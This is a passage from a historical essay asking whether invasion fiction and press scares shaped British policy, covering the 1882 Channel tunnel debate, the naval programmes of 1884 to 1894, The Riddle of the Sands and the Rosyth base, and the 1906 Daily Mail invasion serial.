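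Keeling's other claim, that the War Office stirred up the alarm in the press, is stronger. *The Times* had made many of Wolseley's points in June 1881, with no effect. When Wolseley, a famous general, made them eight months later, the newspapers turned against the tunnel within weeks. But the campaign came from the army's senior officers rather than the War Office as a whole, since Childers favoured the tunnel even though he had let the memorandum out.

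Many editors turned against the tunnel without believing it would lead to an invasion. The liberal *Daily News* had looked forward in October 1881 to the moment when the English and French miners would meet. By the end of February it was writing that Dunsany's and Wolseley's fears "may be utter folly" but that a great many other people shared them, and on 18 March it came out against the tunnel because it expected endless scares and expense. Editors at several other papers reasoned the same way. They feared the tunnel would cause panics, and they saw the row over Wolseley's article as an early example.

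The historian Duncan Redford studies the opposition through what living on an island meant to the British. The Riddle of the Sands' *Channel Tunnel Plans and Fears*, on a website about invasion literature, summarises his 2014 article, which follows the objections up to 1975 and argues that ideas of island security changed with technology, above all with the aeroplane. Redford's approach helps explain why Wolseley's appeal to the sea worked so well once he had made it. It does less to explain the timing, since Britain's geography was the same in 1875, when *The Times* praised the scheme.

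### The stories and the memoranda

The idea of an attack through the tunnel predated Wolseley's memorandum. A few War Office papers had called the tunnel a possible threat in 1875. The next year an author calling himself Cassandra published *The Channel Tunnel; or, England's Ruin*, in which the German Emperor defeats France and then encourages his subjects to visit England through the new tunnel. When the number of travellers peaks, he manoeuvres England into declaring war. England loses in about a month and must pay an enormous indemnity.

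Cassandra's travellers, some of whom turn out to be soldiers, somewhat resemble Wolseley's trainload of French troops. But hardly anyone noticed the book, and nothing suggests that Wolseley had read it. His version also differs in an important way, since Cassandra's Germans arrive openly and wait for a war, whereas Wolseley's French use the train to start one. An officer considering a railway under the sea could easily have thought of that without reading a novel.

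For the stories of 1882 and 1883, the dates suggest influence in the opposite direction. The Riddle of the Sands' *Invasion by Channel Tunnel* lists seven titles from those two years, though one is a clergyman's letter to Gladstone and another pretends to be a set of secret German memoranda. The best known is *How John Bull Lost London*, by "Grip", in which the French seize the tunnel by a trick, win a battle at Guildford and occupy the capital. The Publishers' Circular advertised it on 1 March 1882, about a month after Dunsany's article. That was long enough to write and print a short book, and Grip could work from Wolseley's scenario, which was in every newspaper. This doesn't prove borrowing, but if anyone borrowed in 1882, it was probably the novelists.

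*Punch* soon parodied the formula. In its *Death or Dividends! Or, How It Will Be Done* (1882), war breaks out over a duty on mixed pickles. In a *Punch* sketch from August 1887, French troops disguised as tourists arrive by the night mail and seize the approaches to the tunnel. The sketch also includes the key to the flooding apparatus, so it combines Cassandra's travellers with the sort of defences the War Office committee had proposed.

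The novelists were more optimistic than Wolseley, who warned of "national annihilation", with a victorious France keeping the tunnel's English entrance for good. In Grip's story, London is free again by 1890. In C. Forth's *The Surprise of the Channel Tunnel* (1883), the British drive the invader out and then make it high treason to propose another tunnel. The narrator of *The Battle of Boulogne* (1882), a former French prime minister living as a refugee in Soho, explains how he ruined France by trying to attack through the tunnel. That story could reasonably have left a reader less worried about the scheme.

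Wolseley also wrote his memorandum for effect, and in that sense this official paper was the most effective invasion story of 1882. He had always meant to publish it as a magazine article, and in it he compared a conscript army to an ogre and a vampire. Sir Andrew Clarke, an army engineer who knew about railways, objected that no railway had ever been used to advance an entire army, and that the British would have plenty of time to retake the entrance. Wolseley never answered him.

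### Did the fiction add anything?

Invasion stories probably had very little effect on the decision. The Cabinet had divided by 11 February, and there is no sign that any minister had read one of the new stories by then. The newspapers that changed sides addressed the arguments of Wolseley and Dunsany, and Lansdowne's committee concentrated on fortresses, conscription and surprise attack, all of which appeared in the officers' evidence. Cassandra had tried fiction without a general's support in 1876 and failed. The tunnel's opponents also had an advantage that Chesney lacked, because they were asking the government to refuse something. Refusal cost the Treasury nothing and suited both Liberals who hated military spending and soldiers who wanted more of it.

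The best contemporary evidence for literary influence is Gladstone's 1888 speech, in which he said that "literary authorities were brought to back up the military authorities" and complained of great poets conjuring up "phantoms of danger". But he seems to have meant Tennyson and Knowles's other signatories more than the novelists, and in his account the soldiers came first. The stories may still have helped to keep the alarm going. The *St James's Gazette*, in a review that the publisher quoted in the advertisement, expected Grip's book to settle the question for many undecided readers, but it had already opposed the tunnel on 2 February, on Wolseley's authority.

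Gladstone is the one reader whose reaction is on record. His diary shows that he read *How John Bull Lost London* on 11 March 1882, the same day he visited the tunnel works. He continued to support the tunnel in Cabinet, and six years later he told the Commons that the arguments against it were "mere and sheer bugbears".

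## The navy scares of 1884, 1888 and 1893

The Channel tunnel's opponents only needed ministers to refuse it, but navalists, who campaigned in public for a larger navy, needed them to spend millions of pounds. Between 1884 and 1894 three governments did so, each after a scare about the state of the fleet. Journalists and naval officers ran the campaigns, mostly with articles, letters and speeches. Some of them also wrote stories, though most of these came late.

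### Stead and his informants

In January 1884 Gladstone's Cabinet cut about £2 million from the army and navy's funding requests. Later that year Lord Northbrook, the First Lord of the Admiralty, said that if he had three or four million pounds more tomorrow, his great difficulty would be deciding how to spend it. O'Shea (2017), in *The Anatomy of Panic*, accepts that Northbrook was talking only about large ironclads, which new inventions might soon make obsolete. His critics took him to mean the whole navy.

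W. T. Stead edited the *Pall Mall Gazette*, a London evening paper with Radical Liberal readers. On 15 September he put twelve questions to the Admiralty in *What is the Truth about the Navy?*, covering its guns, cruisers, docks and crews, and the overseas coaling stations where steamships refuelled. He addressed his case to Liberals. Cobden had once said he would spend a hundred million pounds, if necessary, to stay superior to France at sea, and Gladstone had campaigned in 1880 on naval supremacy. Stead also argued that free trade made the fleet more important, because two-thirds of the nation's bread now came from overseas.

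Three days later an anonymous contributor, "One Who Knows the Facts", answered the questions over five gloomy pages. In *A Startling Revelation*, Stead told readers that he had checked the answers against the published estimates and shown them to authorities in the service. He particularly stressed that Britain had spent as much on its navy fifteen years earlier as France, Italy, Germany and Russia together, but now spent £11 million to their £15 million. This is less alarming than he made it sound, because a war against all four at once was very unlikely and Britain still spent nearly three-quarters of their combined total.

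The information came largely from people who wanted a bigger navy. Hugh Arnold-Forster, the future Admiralty minister, approached Stead that summer and persuaded him that the fleet was in danger. Stead then interviewed Sir Astley Cooper Key, who as First Naval Lord was the government's senior naval adviser. Reginald Brett, a well-connected Liberal, passed on what he knew of a secret report on colonial defences. Captain John Fisher of the navy's gunnery school supplied more. O'Shea thinks Fisher's superior, Admiral Sir Geoffrey Phipps Hornby, probably prompted him to do so.

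Little of this was new. Arnold-Forster had made the same case in a monthly magazine in January 1883, retired admirals had been writing to the newspapers, and Conservative MPs had raised it in the Commons. Ministers had dismissed them all. Stead brought the argument to Liberal readers who had assumed that all was well, and kept at it for almost two months. He printed letters from admirals, extracts from friendly newspapers and, for balance, an occasional opponent. When he quoted the *Saturday Review* for support, he cut the passage naming others who had published similar facts before him. He also lobbied Gladstone in person and by letter.

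### The Cabinet gives way

On 11 November the Cabinet was discussing an extra vote of several hundred thousand pounds. By the end of the month Hugh Childers, now Chancellor of the Exchequer, had a plan to spend £10,725,000 on the army and navy over five years. Gladstone got the Cabinet to cut this to £5,525,000 on 2 December, and ministers announced the programme that evening. It provided £3.1 million for ships and £1.6 million for naval guns, according to an official statement of 1887 in Hansard. The other £825,000 was for coaling stations.

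The case that the articles influenced policy is unusually good here. They came before the decision, ministers had not acted on the same facts a year earlier, and people close to the decision mentioned the newspaper in private. Childers wrote that its "furious demand" for spending had met with considerable approval. Edward Hamilton, Gladstone's private secretary, complained in his diary that the programme, if the navy needed it, was "a surrender to the scare got up in the Pall Mall Gazette".

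The jump from several hundred thousand pounds to five and a half million is somewhat misleading, since the larger sum was spread over five years, or about £1.1 million a year. Ministers were also under pressure from Cooper Key, who advised in October that he could not keep the navy supreme on its current funding, and from MPs who wanted orders for private shipyards that were short of work. Some increase was likely even without Stead, but he probably did most to make it large and to bring it about in December, outside the usual budget season.

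Parliament accepted the plan calmly. The Spectator reported that both Houses saw it as a fair compromise between doing nothing and giving way to the alarmists, and conceded that the alarmists had been right about guns and torpedo boats. In 1887 the Admiralty officially stated that the Liberals had acted "under popular pressure". But the Conservatives were in office by then and had an incentive to suggest that their opponents had neglected the fleet until the public forced them to act.

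The programme also changed after its announcement. The Spectator's list had three ironclads, two rams, fifteen cruisers of various sizes and thirty torpedo boats. The official list in 1887 had two ironclads, eleven cruisers and fourteen torpedo boats, and the hulls and engines had cost £502,000 more than planned. In the spring of 1885 the government was trimming the navy's increase for the year. O'Shea thinks it took a confrontation with Russia over Afghanistan to turn the promises into decisive action. That April Parliament voted £11 million for the army and navy, partly to prepare for war.

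### Beresford and Hornby

By 1888 the Conservatives were cutting the naval estimates, just as reports arrived of French preparations at Toulon. In January Captain Lord Charles Beresford, the junior naval member of the Board of Admiralty, resigned. He was an MP and famous for taking a small warship close under the guns of Alexandria in 1882. The immediate issue was a cut in salaries at the new Naval Intelligence Department, but he turned it into an attack on the whole system, under which a politician could speak for the naval lords without their agreement.

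Hornby gave the campaign authority, as he had commanded the Mediterranean fleet and other officers regarded him as the country's best fighting admiral. Beresford and other officers did most of the organising, with three businessmen from the City of London. On 10 May they placed a notice in *The Times* headed "Strictly non-political", declaring the country unprepared for a war that might come at any moment. In private they hoped a public meeting would become a "City scarecrow" to frighten the London Chamber of Commerce into action.

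On 28 May Hornby lectured at the Chamber on how to protect merchant ships. He argued that the navy needed 186 cruisers, based on the number of warships Britain had used against Napoleon and the growth of trade since. The navy had 42, and he put the cost of the other 144 at £33.5 million. In October Beresford begged him not to ask for so much, in case taxpayers decided to accept the risk instead.

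Keeling points out that few people from outside London came to the campaign's "national defence meeting", and that nearly all of those were officers or rich businessmen. O'Shea, who takes the campaign's public support more seriously, agrees that naval men dominated the City audience. But the Chamber represented large taxpayers, and it was difficult for a Chancellor to argue that they could not afford to pay when they were offering to.

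That summer the navy's annual manoeuvres gave the public a vivid picture of a French attack. One fleet, playing the French, had to escape from two Irish ports blockaded by a stronger fleet. Several of its ships slipped out, raided the coasts and demanded imaginary ransoms from undefended towns, and the fleet then staged an attack on Liverpool. Henry Campbell-Bannerman, a Liberal who had spoken for the Admiralty in 1884, asked in the Commons whether the Admiralty was trying to teach civilians a lesson. The First Lord, Lord George Hamilton, evaded the question.

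### The Naval Defence Act

The government appointed three admirals to study the manoeuvres, and they concluded that the navy was too weak to blockade even one major power while carrying out its other wartime duties. They also endorsed the two-power standard, the rule that the British navy should equal the next two strongest navies combined, then France's and Russia's. Historians have often traced the Naval Defence Act of 1889 to their report.

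The dates do not fit this explanation well. In July 1888, before the manoeuvres had produced any results, the naval lords had drawn up a secret plan for 65 ships in case of war with France and Russia together. On 13 July Lord George was still telling the Commons that the government had "no intention of making such a sudden addition" to the fleet. The bill he presented the following March listed the ships in the July plan plus five more cruisers.

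| | Naval lords' plan, July 1888 | Beresford's proposal, December 1888 | Naval Defence Act, 1889 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-class battleships | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Second-class battleships | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Cruisers | 37 | 40 | 42 |
| Torpedo vessels | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Total ships | 65 | 70 | 70 |
| Cost | £18.6 million | just over £20 million | £21.5 million |

The royal dockyards were to build 38 of the ships for £11.5 million, including guns, out of the ordinary estimates. Private yards were to build the other 32, funded by a £10 million loan repaid over seven years. Because the programme was set out in an Act, a later government could not quietly drop it.

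Beresford claimed credit for all this in his memoirs. The table gives him some support, since he proposed seventy ships three months before the government did, but in September he had asked for only five ironclads and twenty cruisers. O'Shea suspects that he knew what the Admiralty was planning. Charles Hotham, one of the naval lords who signed the July plan, was writing regularly to Hornby, and Hornby to Beresford. A campaigner who hears of a decision early can demand it in public and then appear to have won it, so a match between his demands and government policy is weaker evidence of his influence than it seems, especially if he had friends inside the department.

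The campaign may still have affected the July plan. Sir Arthur Hood, the First Naval Lord, had said that six more cruisers would be enough by 1890, and Hotham wrote to Hornby that July that Hood thought the navy strong enough. Yet Hood signed a plan that included 37 cruisers. O'Shea suggests that the public campaign had encouraged the naval lords, and that they feared the army would get the money instead because Wolseley was warning of a French invasion. The plan also assumed that Britain would have no allies against France and Russia, the one case that Hood thought could justify a new programme.

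### Spencer's complaint

When Gladstone returned to office in 1892, the Act's programme had less than two years to run. A new scare followed in 1893, when Conservatives in parliament and the naval lords in the Admiralty demanded more ships. Earl Spencer, the First Lord, took up their case in Cabinet and asked for the very large increase that became known as the Spencer programme.

On 14 January 1894 Spencer wrote to one of his admirals that he had been ready all along to do what the service and the country wanted. He complained that "whatever we do will be claimed as the result of the scare", and that his opponents would take the credit while he had the work and the worry.

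He had a point, and it applies to most claims that public alarm moved a government. Agitators want to show that they won, ministers want to show that they acted on their own judgement, and opponents of the spending like to call it a surrender to panic. All of them would probably have said much the same whether or not the scare had made any difference. Spencer's letter cannot settle the matter either, because he had his own reputation to protect.

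The Admiralty's chief designer, William White, had worked out the building schedule for the 1889 programme in detail, and he expected the navy to start laying down further ships in 1893–94 to keep the dockyards employed. So some new programme was already due when the 1893 scare began. We cannot tell from White's schedule how big that programme would have been without the scare, and its size was what the Cabinet quarrelled over.

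O'Shea thinks that public support gave Spencer leverage over colleagues who wanted to economise. That is plausible, even if Spencer wanted the ships from the start. But Gladstone objected in a memorandum on 20 January that the plan went beyond what the public expected, threatened sound finance and gave in to "alarmism". He refused to "dress Liberalism in Tory clothes". If he was right about the public, the admirals were asking for more than the scare required. He lost the argument in Cabinet and resigned in March.

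According to Keeling, the Navy League, a pressure group for a stronger fleet, dates from 1895. That is too late for it to have influenced any of the three programmes. The League gave navalists a permanent organisation, whereas before they had needed a fresh scare each time a building programme neared its end.

### Was the navy weak, and did the public care?

O'Shea and Keeling disagree more about what lay behind these scares than about how they worked. O'Shea argues that navalists and officers overcame politicians who wanted to limit spending by convincing ministers that the public wanted ships. Keeling argues that the 1889 Act rested on exaggeration and had little popular support, and that the officers succeeded because they misrepresented public opinion and the Liberals answered them badly.

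Keeling's best evidence against a national consensus is that Liberal MPs voted repeatedly against the bill in April and May 1889. But the votes do not prove that Liberals opposed the ships. Much of the debate was about the loan and the seven years of repayments, and Gladstone told Stead that he wanted Britain to remain the first naval power but saw no reason to take shipbuilding out of parliament's yearly control. A Liberal could vote against the bill for that reason alone. On the wider public, Keeling's argument seems stronger to me, if only because the supposed groundswell repeatedly turns out to be officers, editors and City men.

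The naval historian John Beeler, as O'Shea summarises him, argues that Britain already met the two-power standard in spending by 1888, that its rivals were making little effort, and that public clamour pushed the naval lords into the Act against their better judgement. Roger Parkinson, another revisionist, argues that the alarmists inflated French strength by counting wooden-hulled battleships of a kind the Royal Navy was already retiring. O'Shea replies that contemporaries could not easily tell how effective such ships were, because the ships had powerful guns and thick armour and nobody had fought a major naval war with modern ships.

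Politicians comparing the fleets could easily get the answer they wanted by choosing which ships to count. In 1883 the Admiralty's spokesman, Sir Thomas Brassey, said Britain had ten first-class battleships to France's three. A Conservative MP then redefined the class by weight of gun and thickness of armour, included ships still under construction, and counted ten British ships against eighteen French. Figures that Gladstone received from colleagues in November 1884 support the revisionists. Britain had 342,000 tons of armoured ships, against 300,000 for France, Italy and Russia combined. The three rivals would overtake Britain in 1888 only if it added no new ships, which Childers thought improbable.

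Navalists answered such figures by arguing that the navy should be judged by the trade and territory it had to protect, regardless of the size of rival fleets. This was a fair point about cruisers, since a few raiders could do disproportionate damage. But the argument set no obvious limit on spending, as Hornby's 144 cruisers showed.

Beeler attributes the Act to public clamour, while Keeling doubts there was much. The two views are compatible if ministers acted on what newspapers and admirals told them was public opinion. I think this is the most likely account of 1888. It fits 1884 less well, because Stead did win over a good part of the Liberal press.

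### The naval writers' stories

Several of these campaigners also wrote fiction. Arnold-Forster, who had set Stead to work in 1884 and was in Hornby's audience in May 1888, published *In a Conning Tower*, a story about a duel between ironclads, that July. George Clarke's *The Last Great Naval War* came out in 1891. The journalist William Laird Clowes and Rear-Admiral Philip Colomb, a leading thinker of the blue-water school, both gave their names to the City notice. Clowes published *The Captain of the "Mary Rose"*, about a war with France, in 1892, and Colomb was one of several experts who wrote *The Great War of 189–*, published as a book in 1893.

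None of these stories could have influenced the programme of 1884, and only Arnold-Forster's appeared before the Act of 1889. His came out in the same month as the naval lords' secret plan, so at most it helped prepare readers for a decision already taking shape. The other three could have influenced the Spencer programme, but there is no sign that they did. Spencer complained of "the Press and its readers", and Gladstone blamed the armed forces and alarmism in general. In the private papers that O'Shea quotes on 1884 and 1888, politicians discuss newspapers, admirals and one another, but not fiction.

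The stories seem to have been another way for their writers to make a case they were already making in articles and lectures. Cesario (2016), in *The Admiralty, Popular Navalism, and the Journalist as Middleman, 1884-1914*, argues that officers, editors and politicians first built the movement through private cooperation, and that cheap fiction and the Navy League later grew out of it. The dates fit this order. Fiction may have helped ordinary readers imagine a kind of battle that nobody had yet seen, and so made the experts' warnings easier to believe. That influence would matter, but it would leave few traces in a minister's papers.

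The threat of invasion, the subject of Chesney's story, brought the army surprisingly little benefit in these years. In the autumn of 1888 Edward Stanhope, the Secretary of State for War, had British consuls count the steamships in France's northern ports. They found more than 110,000 tons of shipping, and Stanhope estimated that an army of 30,000 men needed only 45,000 tons. He told the Cabinet that the French could assemble such a force in secret and send it across quickly. But he recommended finishing the harbour at Dover, keeping naval vessels there to resist a landing, and adding only a very small number of soldiers.

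## The Riddle of the Sands and the North Sea bases, 1903

The naval writers of the 1890s had mostly imagined a war with France. Erskine Childers made Germany the invader in *The Riddle of the Sands*, published in May 1903. Popular accounts credit the novel with giving Britain a naval base and a fleet on the North Sea. Childers was a clerk in the House of Commons, a Boer War veteran and a relative of Hugh Childers, the former Chancellor. He was also a keen yachtsman and had sailed the coast where he set the story.

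### The barge scheme

Two Englishmen, Davies and Carruthers, take a small yacht among the islands and sandbanks of Germany's Frisian coast. Davies suspects a man called Dollmann of having tried to wreck him there on an earlier trip, and Dollmann turns out to be a former Royal Navy officer in German service. Near the end, Carruthers hides on a tug towing a barge out to sea and realises that the Germans are preparing to invade England.

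In Childers's epilogue, reprinted online as Standard Ebooks' *Epilogue*, a fictional editor summarises Dollmann's secret memorandum setting out the plan. Dollmann rejects ordinary troopships because the English would hear of them weeks before they sailed, and because moving men into boats off an open beach is slow and dangerous. He proposes to load infantry and light field guns into large seagoing barges, tow them across behind shallow-draught tugs, and run them straight onto the shore at high tide. The barges would start from seven small streams, which the Germans would deepen under the pretext of improving trade with the islands' holiday resorts. All seven groups would have to leave on one tide, and six of the streams are deep enough for only about two and a half hours in every twelve. The crossing to the Wash, on the Lincolnshire coast, would take thirty to thirty-four hours.

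Dollmann thinks Germany could not attack alone for at least ten years, so he assumes a coalition of three powers in which Germany stays neutral until the other two have beaten or crippled the British fleet. He also concedes that the expedition is doomed if the British find out in time and get a swarm of small boats among the barges as they leave.

Childers also answered the blue-water school's argument that an enemy who had beaten the fleet could simply starve Britain. He replied in the epilogue that neither side was likely to win command of the sea outright, that it would "hang in the balance for an indefinite time", and that a blockade would probably need at least two years to force a surrender. Chesney had left this situation out of *The Battle of Dorking*.

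Childers complained that Britain had no competent authority in charge of national defence, too few trained seamen in reserve, and "no North Sea naval base, no North Sea Fleet, and no North Sea policy". Davies, who speaks for Childers on these subjects, wants the navy to enrol yachtsmen who know the coasts.

### The claim and the dates

According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history website, Winston Churchill credited the novel with the decision to build bases on the north-east coast. Churchill ran the Admiralty from 1911, but in 1903 he was a backbench MP and had no part in the decision. Moran and Johnson, in *In the Service of Empire*, a 2010 article on British spy thrillers, conclude that the book had "a profound effect on British naval policy". *Seapower in Culture*, a 2012 post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, makes the milder claim that the book raised concern about Germany and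 drew public attention to the navy. That may well be true but would be difficult to test.

The stronger claim can easily be tested against the government's own account, in Hansard, of how it chose the base. On 5 March 1903 the Prime Minister, Arthur Balfour, told the Commons that the Admiralty had appointed a committee three years earlier to study dockyard space. In January 1902 the committee had reported that the existing ports would soon be unable to hold all the navy's ships, and had recommended a new establishment on the Firth of Forth, in Scotland. The Admiralty agreed, and had been negotiating "for some months" for the land at Rosyth, on the north shore.

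| Date | Base and fleet | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| March 1900 | Admiralty appoints the dockyard committee | |
| Spring 1901 | | Childers starts work |
| January 1902 | Committee recommends the Forth | |
| December 1902 | | Childers submits his draft |
| 5 March 1903 | Balfour announces the base | |
| Mid-March 1903 | Ministers describe the new Home Fleet | Childers dates his postscript "March 1903" |
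| May 1903 | | Publication |
| 1909 | Construction gets under way at Rosyth | |

Nobody at the Admiralty could have acted on an early copy either, because the committee reported eleven months before Childers sent his publisher a draft. The publisher then asked for drastic changes. Ministers named the committee's members in parliament a week after the announcement (Hansard, 12 March). They were roughly the people one would choose to find room for more ships: the navy's hydrographer, its directors of dockyards and of works, the assistant director of naval intelligence, and Ernest Pretyman, a junior Admiralty minister.

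The decision to create the Home Fleet was also public two months before the novel appeared, though the ships were still assembling. On 14 March The Spectator noted the First Lord's announcement of a Home Squadron "quite independent of the Channel Squadron". Two days later the Admiralty's spokesman told MPs the reason was that the Channel Fleet sometimes had other duties, and some of them had worried that its absence would weaken the defence of home waters (Hansard, 16 March).

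Childers acknowledged this in his postscript, where he wrote that the government had acted "while this book was in the press" and listed a defence committee, the Forth site and a North Sea fleet. He approved of the site and the fleet, but he expected the base to take about ten years and thought the fleet's ships too old to face the main German squadrons. He also asked whether the time had come to train all Englishmen "either for the sea or for the rifle".

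The novel has a slightly stronger claim to have influenced the creation of the volunteer reserve. The government introduced its bill for a Royal Naval Volunteer Reserve in March 1903, and the book appeared before parliament passed it in June. Some writers think the novel's popularity hurried the bill along. But Thomas Brassey, the former Admiralty spokesman, and others had been campaigning for such a force since the Boer War, and the book had been on sale for only a few weeks when the bill passed.

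### Crowded docks or the German fleet?

Balfour said the navy had outgrown its harbours, and he did not mention Germany. Crowding is a good reason to build a new dockyard, but it doesn't fully explain why the Admiralty wanted one in Scotland. Hansard records that Thomas Gibson Bowles, the MP for King's Lynn, raised this in a debate in July. He argued that Chatham was at least as near as the Forth to every part of the northern European coast, that a squadron at Rosyth would be cut off from the rest of the fleet, and that the money should be spent on enlarging the southern yards.

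Other MPs replied that land in the north was cheaper, and that coal, iron and shipbuilders were close by. Sir William Allan, the MP for Gateshead, said that ships from the Baltic could now reach Scotland in twenty-four hours, and that vessels damaged in a North Sea battle should not have to go south for repairs. Pretyman doubted whether it was still wise to keep a base so near an enemy's coast. He also told Bowles that the Admiralty had made its decision before the Committee of Imperial Defence existed, though every member had since agreed to it.

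Neither Allan nor Pretyman named Germany as the enemy. But NQHT's *Rosyth Dockyard 4*, a local heritage page, quotes a *Times* correspondent who had written in March of a squadron "operating in the German Ocean", the old name for the North Sea. A cable of 6 March in Papers Past reported that Berlin newspapers called the new North Sea squadron a menace to Germany, though they professed to see the base as mere coastal defence.

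Historians disagree about when Germany began to drive British naval policy. Matthew Seligmann argues that the Admiralty was already worried about the German fleet in 1902, and treats the creation of the Home Fleet in 1902–03 as evidence. Revisionists such as Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert think that France and Russia, along with the cost of the navy, shaped its plans for some years after that. Seligmann's dating seems to fit the Home Fleet better, since Lord Selborne, the First Lord, told the Cabinet in October 1902 that Germany appeared to be designing its ships for a possible conflict with Britain. It fits Rosyth less clearly, because the Admiralty was at first looking for dock space. On either view, the Admiralty had its reasons for both before Childers's novel was published.

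### How the novel got the credit

The government helped create the confusion by keeping quiet. Balfour said he could not tell the House earlier because the Admiralty was still bargaining for the land, so a decision that had taken three years reached the public only two months before the book. Readers who learned of both at about the same time had no reason to think the decision was much older than the book. Selborne complained in a letter in June that Childers, like many other authors, assumed nothing happened at the Admiralty "except what the public happens to know".

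Rosyth was built so slowly that the novel appears to have come first if the base is dated by its construction. In July 1903 the Admiralty asked for only £200,000 to buy the site and start work, and it could not say what the whole base would cost. The Commons rejected an amendment from MPs who objected by 164 votes to 73, according to a cable in Papers Past. As First Sea Lord, Admiral Fisher disliked the site because an enemy who brought down the Forth Bridge might trap ships behind it. Work was not under way until 1909, on a contract due to finish in 1916.

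That delay also counts against the weaker claim that the book only added political support for the decision, because work on the dockyard had still not started after six years of the novel's popularity. Nobody who spoke in the debate of 3 July mentioned the novel.

The way people quote the book has probably helped too. The line about having no base, no fleet and no policy is in the epilogue, and the correction comes a page or two later in the postscript. Moran and Johnson mistakenly quote the line as part of the postscript, although they later explain that Childers added the postscript because the Admiralty had just chosen a site.

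More generally, the novel was likely to match the policy because Childers took his remedies from a discussion that officers, journalists and MPs were already having. He wrote that others had frequently given "able and authoritative warnings" about Germany. A writer who follows such a discussion closely will often ask for things that the government is about to do. If he publishes a little late, people will credit him with predicting the policy and, after a few years, with causing it.

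### What the Admiralty did with the book

*The Riddle of the Sands* went through three editions by the end of the year, and a cheap issue sold more than 100,000 copies. In August *The Spectator* reviewed it as a romance, though one with "a solid groundwork of fact". Hugh Arnold-Forster, a junior minister at the Admiralty who had written a naval story himself, admired it without reservation. Lord Wolseley, who had led the campaign against the Channel tunnel, also praised it.

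Selborne enjoyed it but disagreed with it. He called faith in the Forth as a shield against Germany "a very common delusion" and said that only ships really mattered. This is an odd view for the minister whose department had just bought the site, unless he wanted it chiefly for docks and repairs, as Balfour had said.

MPs, particularly those with seats on the east coast, pressed him about the invasion plan, and he asked the Naval Intelligence Department for a detailed report. According to Moran and Johnson, the department sent "a couple of experts" to look at the Frisian coast. They reported that the area had too few roads and railways, the water was too shallow, and the Germans would have to build so many wharves, causeways and sheds that they could not keep the embarkation secret. Prince Louis of Battenberg, the director of naval intelligence, reportedly thought the book was an excellent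 novel but rubbish as a war plan.

The report's wording comes from the 1932 memoirs of Edward Gleichen, an army officer, and Moran and Johnson take Battenberg's remark from another historian, so neither quotation is as reliable as the original document would be. The objection is still strong, because Childers made "perfect secrecy" one of the scheme's two principles. He had seen that the streams would need work and had invented a commercial cover for it, but if the preparations were too large to hide, the British would have time to send the small boats that Dollmann feared.

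*The Riddle of the Sands* led the Admiralty to consider whether Germany could invade, but it did not change the Admiralty's view. The Admiralty dismissed the possibility, as it had already dismissed a French invasion.

Childers had more success with his charts. He had written that the British charts of the Frisian coast were worthless and that the Admiralty had apparently never studied the coast's tides and shoals. In January 1906 Julian Corbett, a naval historian advising the Admiralty, wrote to him in a letter marked "Secret" that the Admiralty was anxious for information about the coast. Childers had lunch with Captain Charles Ottley, the new director of naval intelligence, and gave him copies of all his charts. That June an officer at the army's Staff College, who had found the War Office's own charts hopelessly out of date, asked him about landing places on Borkum, Wangerooge and Sylt.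 The officer was looking into possible British raids on Germany, whereas Childers had written the novel to warn of a German landing in England.

Moran and Johnson say that the novel became "core reading" for people in naval policy and espionage. Their evidence includes a 1908 Admiralty order for 117 copies, but these were for its "Fiction Libraries", so the order reflects sailors' reading tastes more than planning. A secret War Office handbook of 1912 is better evidence, since it praised Childers's imagination and urged agents to get to know the book.

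In August 1910 the Germans arrested two British officers, Lieutenant Vivian Brandon of the navy and Captain Bernard Trench of the Royal Marines, who had been gathering information on the defences of the same coast. *The Failure of British Espionage against Germany, 1907–1914* (Hiley, 1983) shows that Admiral Bethell, then director of naval intelligence, had sent them, though popular accounts describe them as amateur yachtsmen on a sailing holiday inspired by the novel. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, insisted that the Foreign Office, the Admiralty and the War Office were "entirely innocent", but the two men told the Germans every detail of their mission. They received four years' detention in a fortress, and the Kaiser pardoned them in 1913.

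At the trial in Leipzig that December, Brandon caused an uproar in court by saying that he had read *The Riddle of the Sands* three times. His answer is good evidence that he knew the book well. The book may have helped him picture the coast or made him keener to go, but it does not explain why Bethell sent him. The Admiralty had wanted better information about those waters since at least 1906, and according to Hiley, both the Admiralty and the War Office regularly used officers on leave to explore the German coast.

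## The Invasion of 1910 and the campaign for conscription

Three years after Childers raised the idea of training all Englishmen for war, the popular thriller writer William Le Queux wrote a newspaper serial to win public support for it. *The Invasion of 1910* ran in the *Daily Mail* from 14 March to 4 July 1906. Field Marshal Lord Roberts, the most admired soldier in Britain, helped Le Queux. Roberts was by then president of the National Service League, which campaigned for compulsory military training.

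The government opened a new inquiry into invasion in 1907, so the serial is more likely than most invasion stories to have influenced ministers. But Britain did not introduce conscription until 1916, during the First World War.

### Making and selling the serial

Alfred Harmsworth, the *Daily Mail*'s owner, who had recently become Lord Northcliffe, had used invasion stories twice before. In 1893 and 1894 his magazine *Answers* ran Le Queux's "The Poisoned Bullet", about a French and Russian attack. According to *Staging the state of exception* (Morrison 2025), Roberts endorsed it with a call for compulsory service. In 1895 Harmsworth stood for parliament in Portsmouth as a Conservative, bought a local newspaper, and serialised "The Siege of Portsmouth" in it until polling day. The writers put real townspeople into the story. One of them, the Crimean War veteran Elwin Thomas, wrote in that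 he would have preferred to die by "an old-fashioned eighty-pounder". The Liberals held both Portsmouth seats.

The 1906 serial was a much bigger undertaking. Morrison says that Roberts and Le Queux spent four months touring southern and eastern England at the newspaper's expense, looking for weak points and likely German routes. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Le Queux, William*, the naval historian H. W. Wilson wrote the chapters on the war at sea. In the story, German agents wreck the railways, and an army lands on the east coast, then shells and occupies London. A volunteer League of Defenders then rises against the invaders.

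In the instalment for 5 May, Londoners under siege regret that the country never adopted Roberts's "scheme for universal service". For the book edition, Le Queux added a passage blaming the British public for its "apathetic attitude towards military efficiency". Chesney had left readers to infer his demands from the plot, but Le Queux made his and Roberts's explicit.

Harmsworth took a full page in *The Times* on 13 March to announce the serial. Men in German uniform paraded through London, and advertisements in rival newspapers listed the places that the enemy would attack the next day. Also on 13 March, a Liberal MP, Rudolph Lehmann, asked whether the government could discourage such material, since it might damage relations with other powers. Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, the new Liberal Prime Minister, replied that he was surprised to see it in newspapers "of which but a few years ago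 we were all proud", but was afraid the government could do nothing (Hansard, 1906). He left the matter to the good sense and good taste of the British people.

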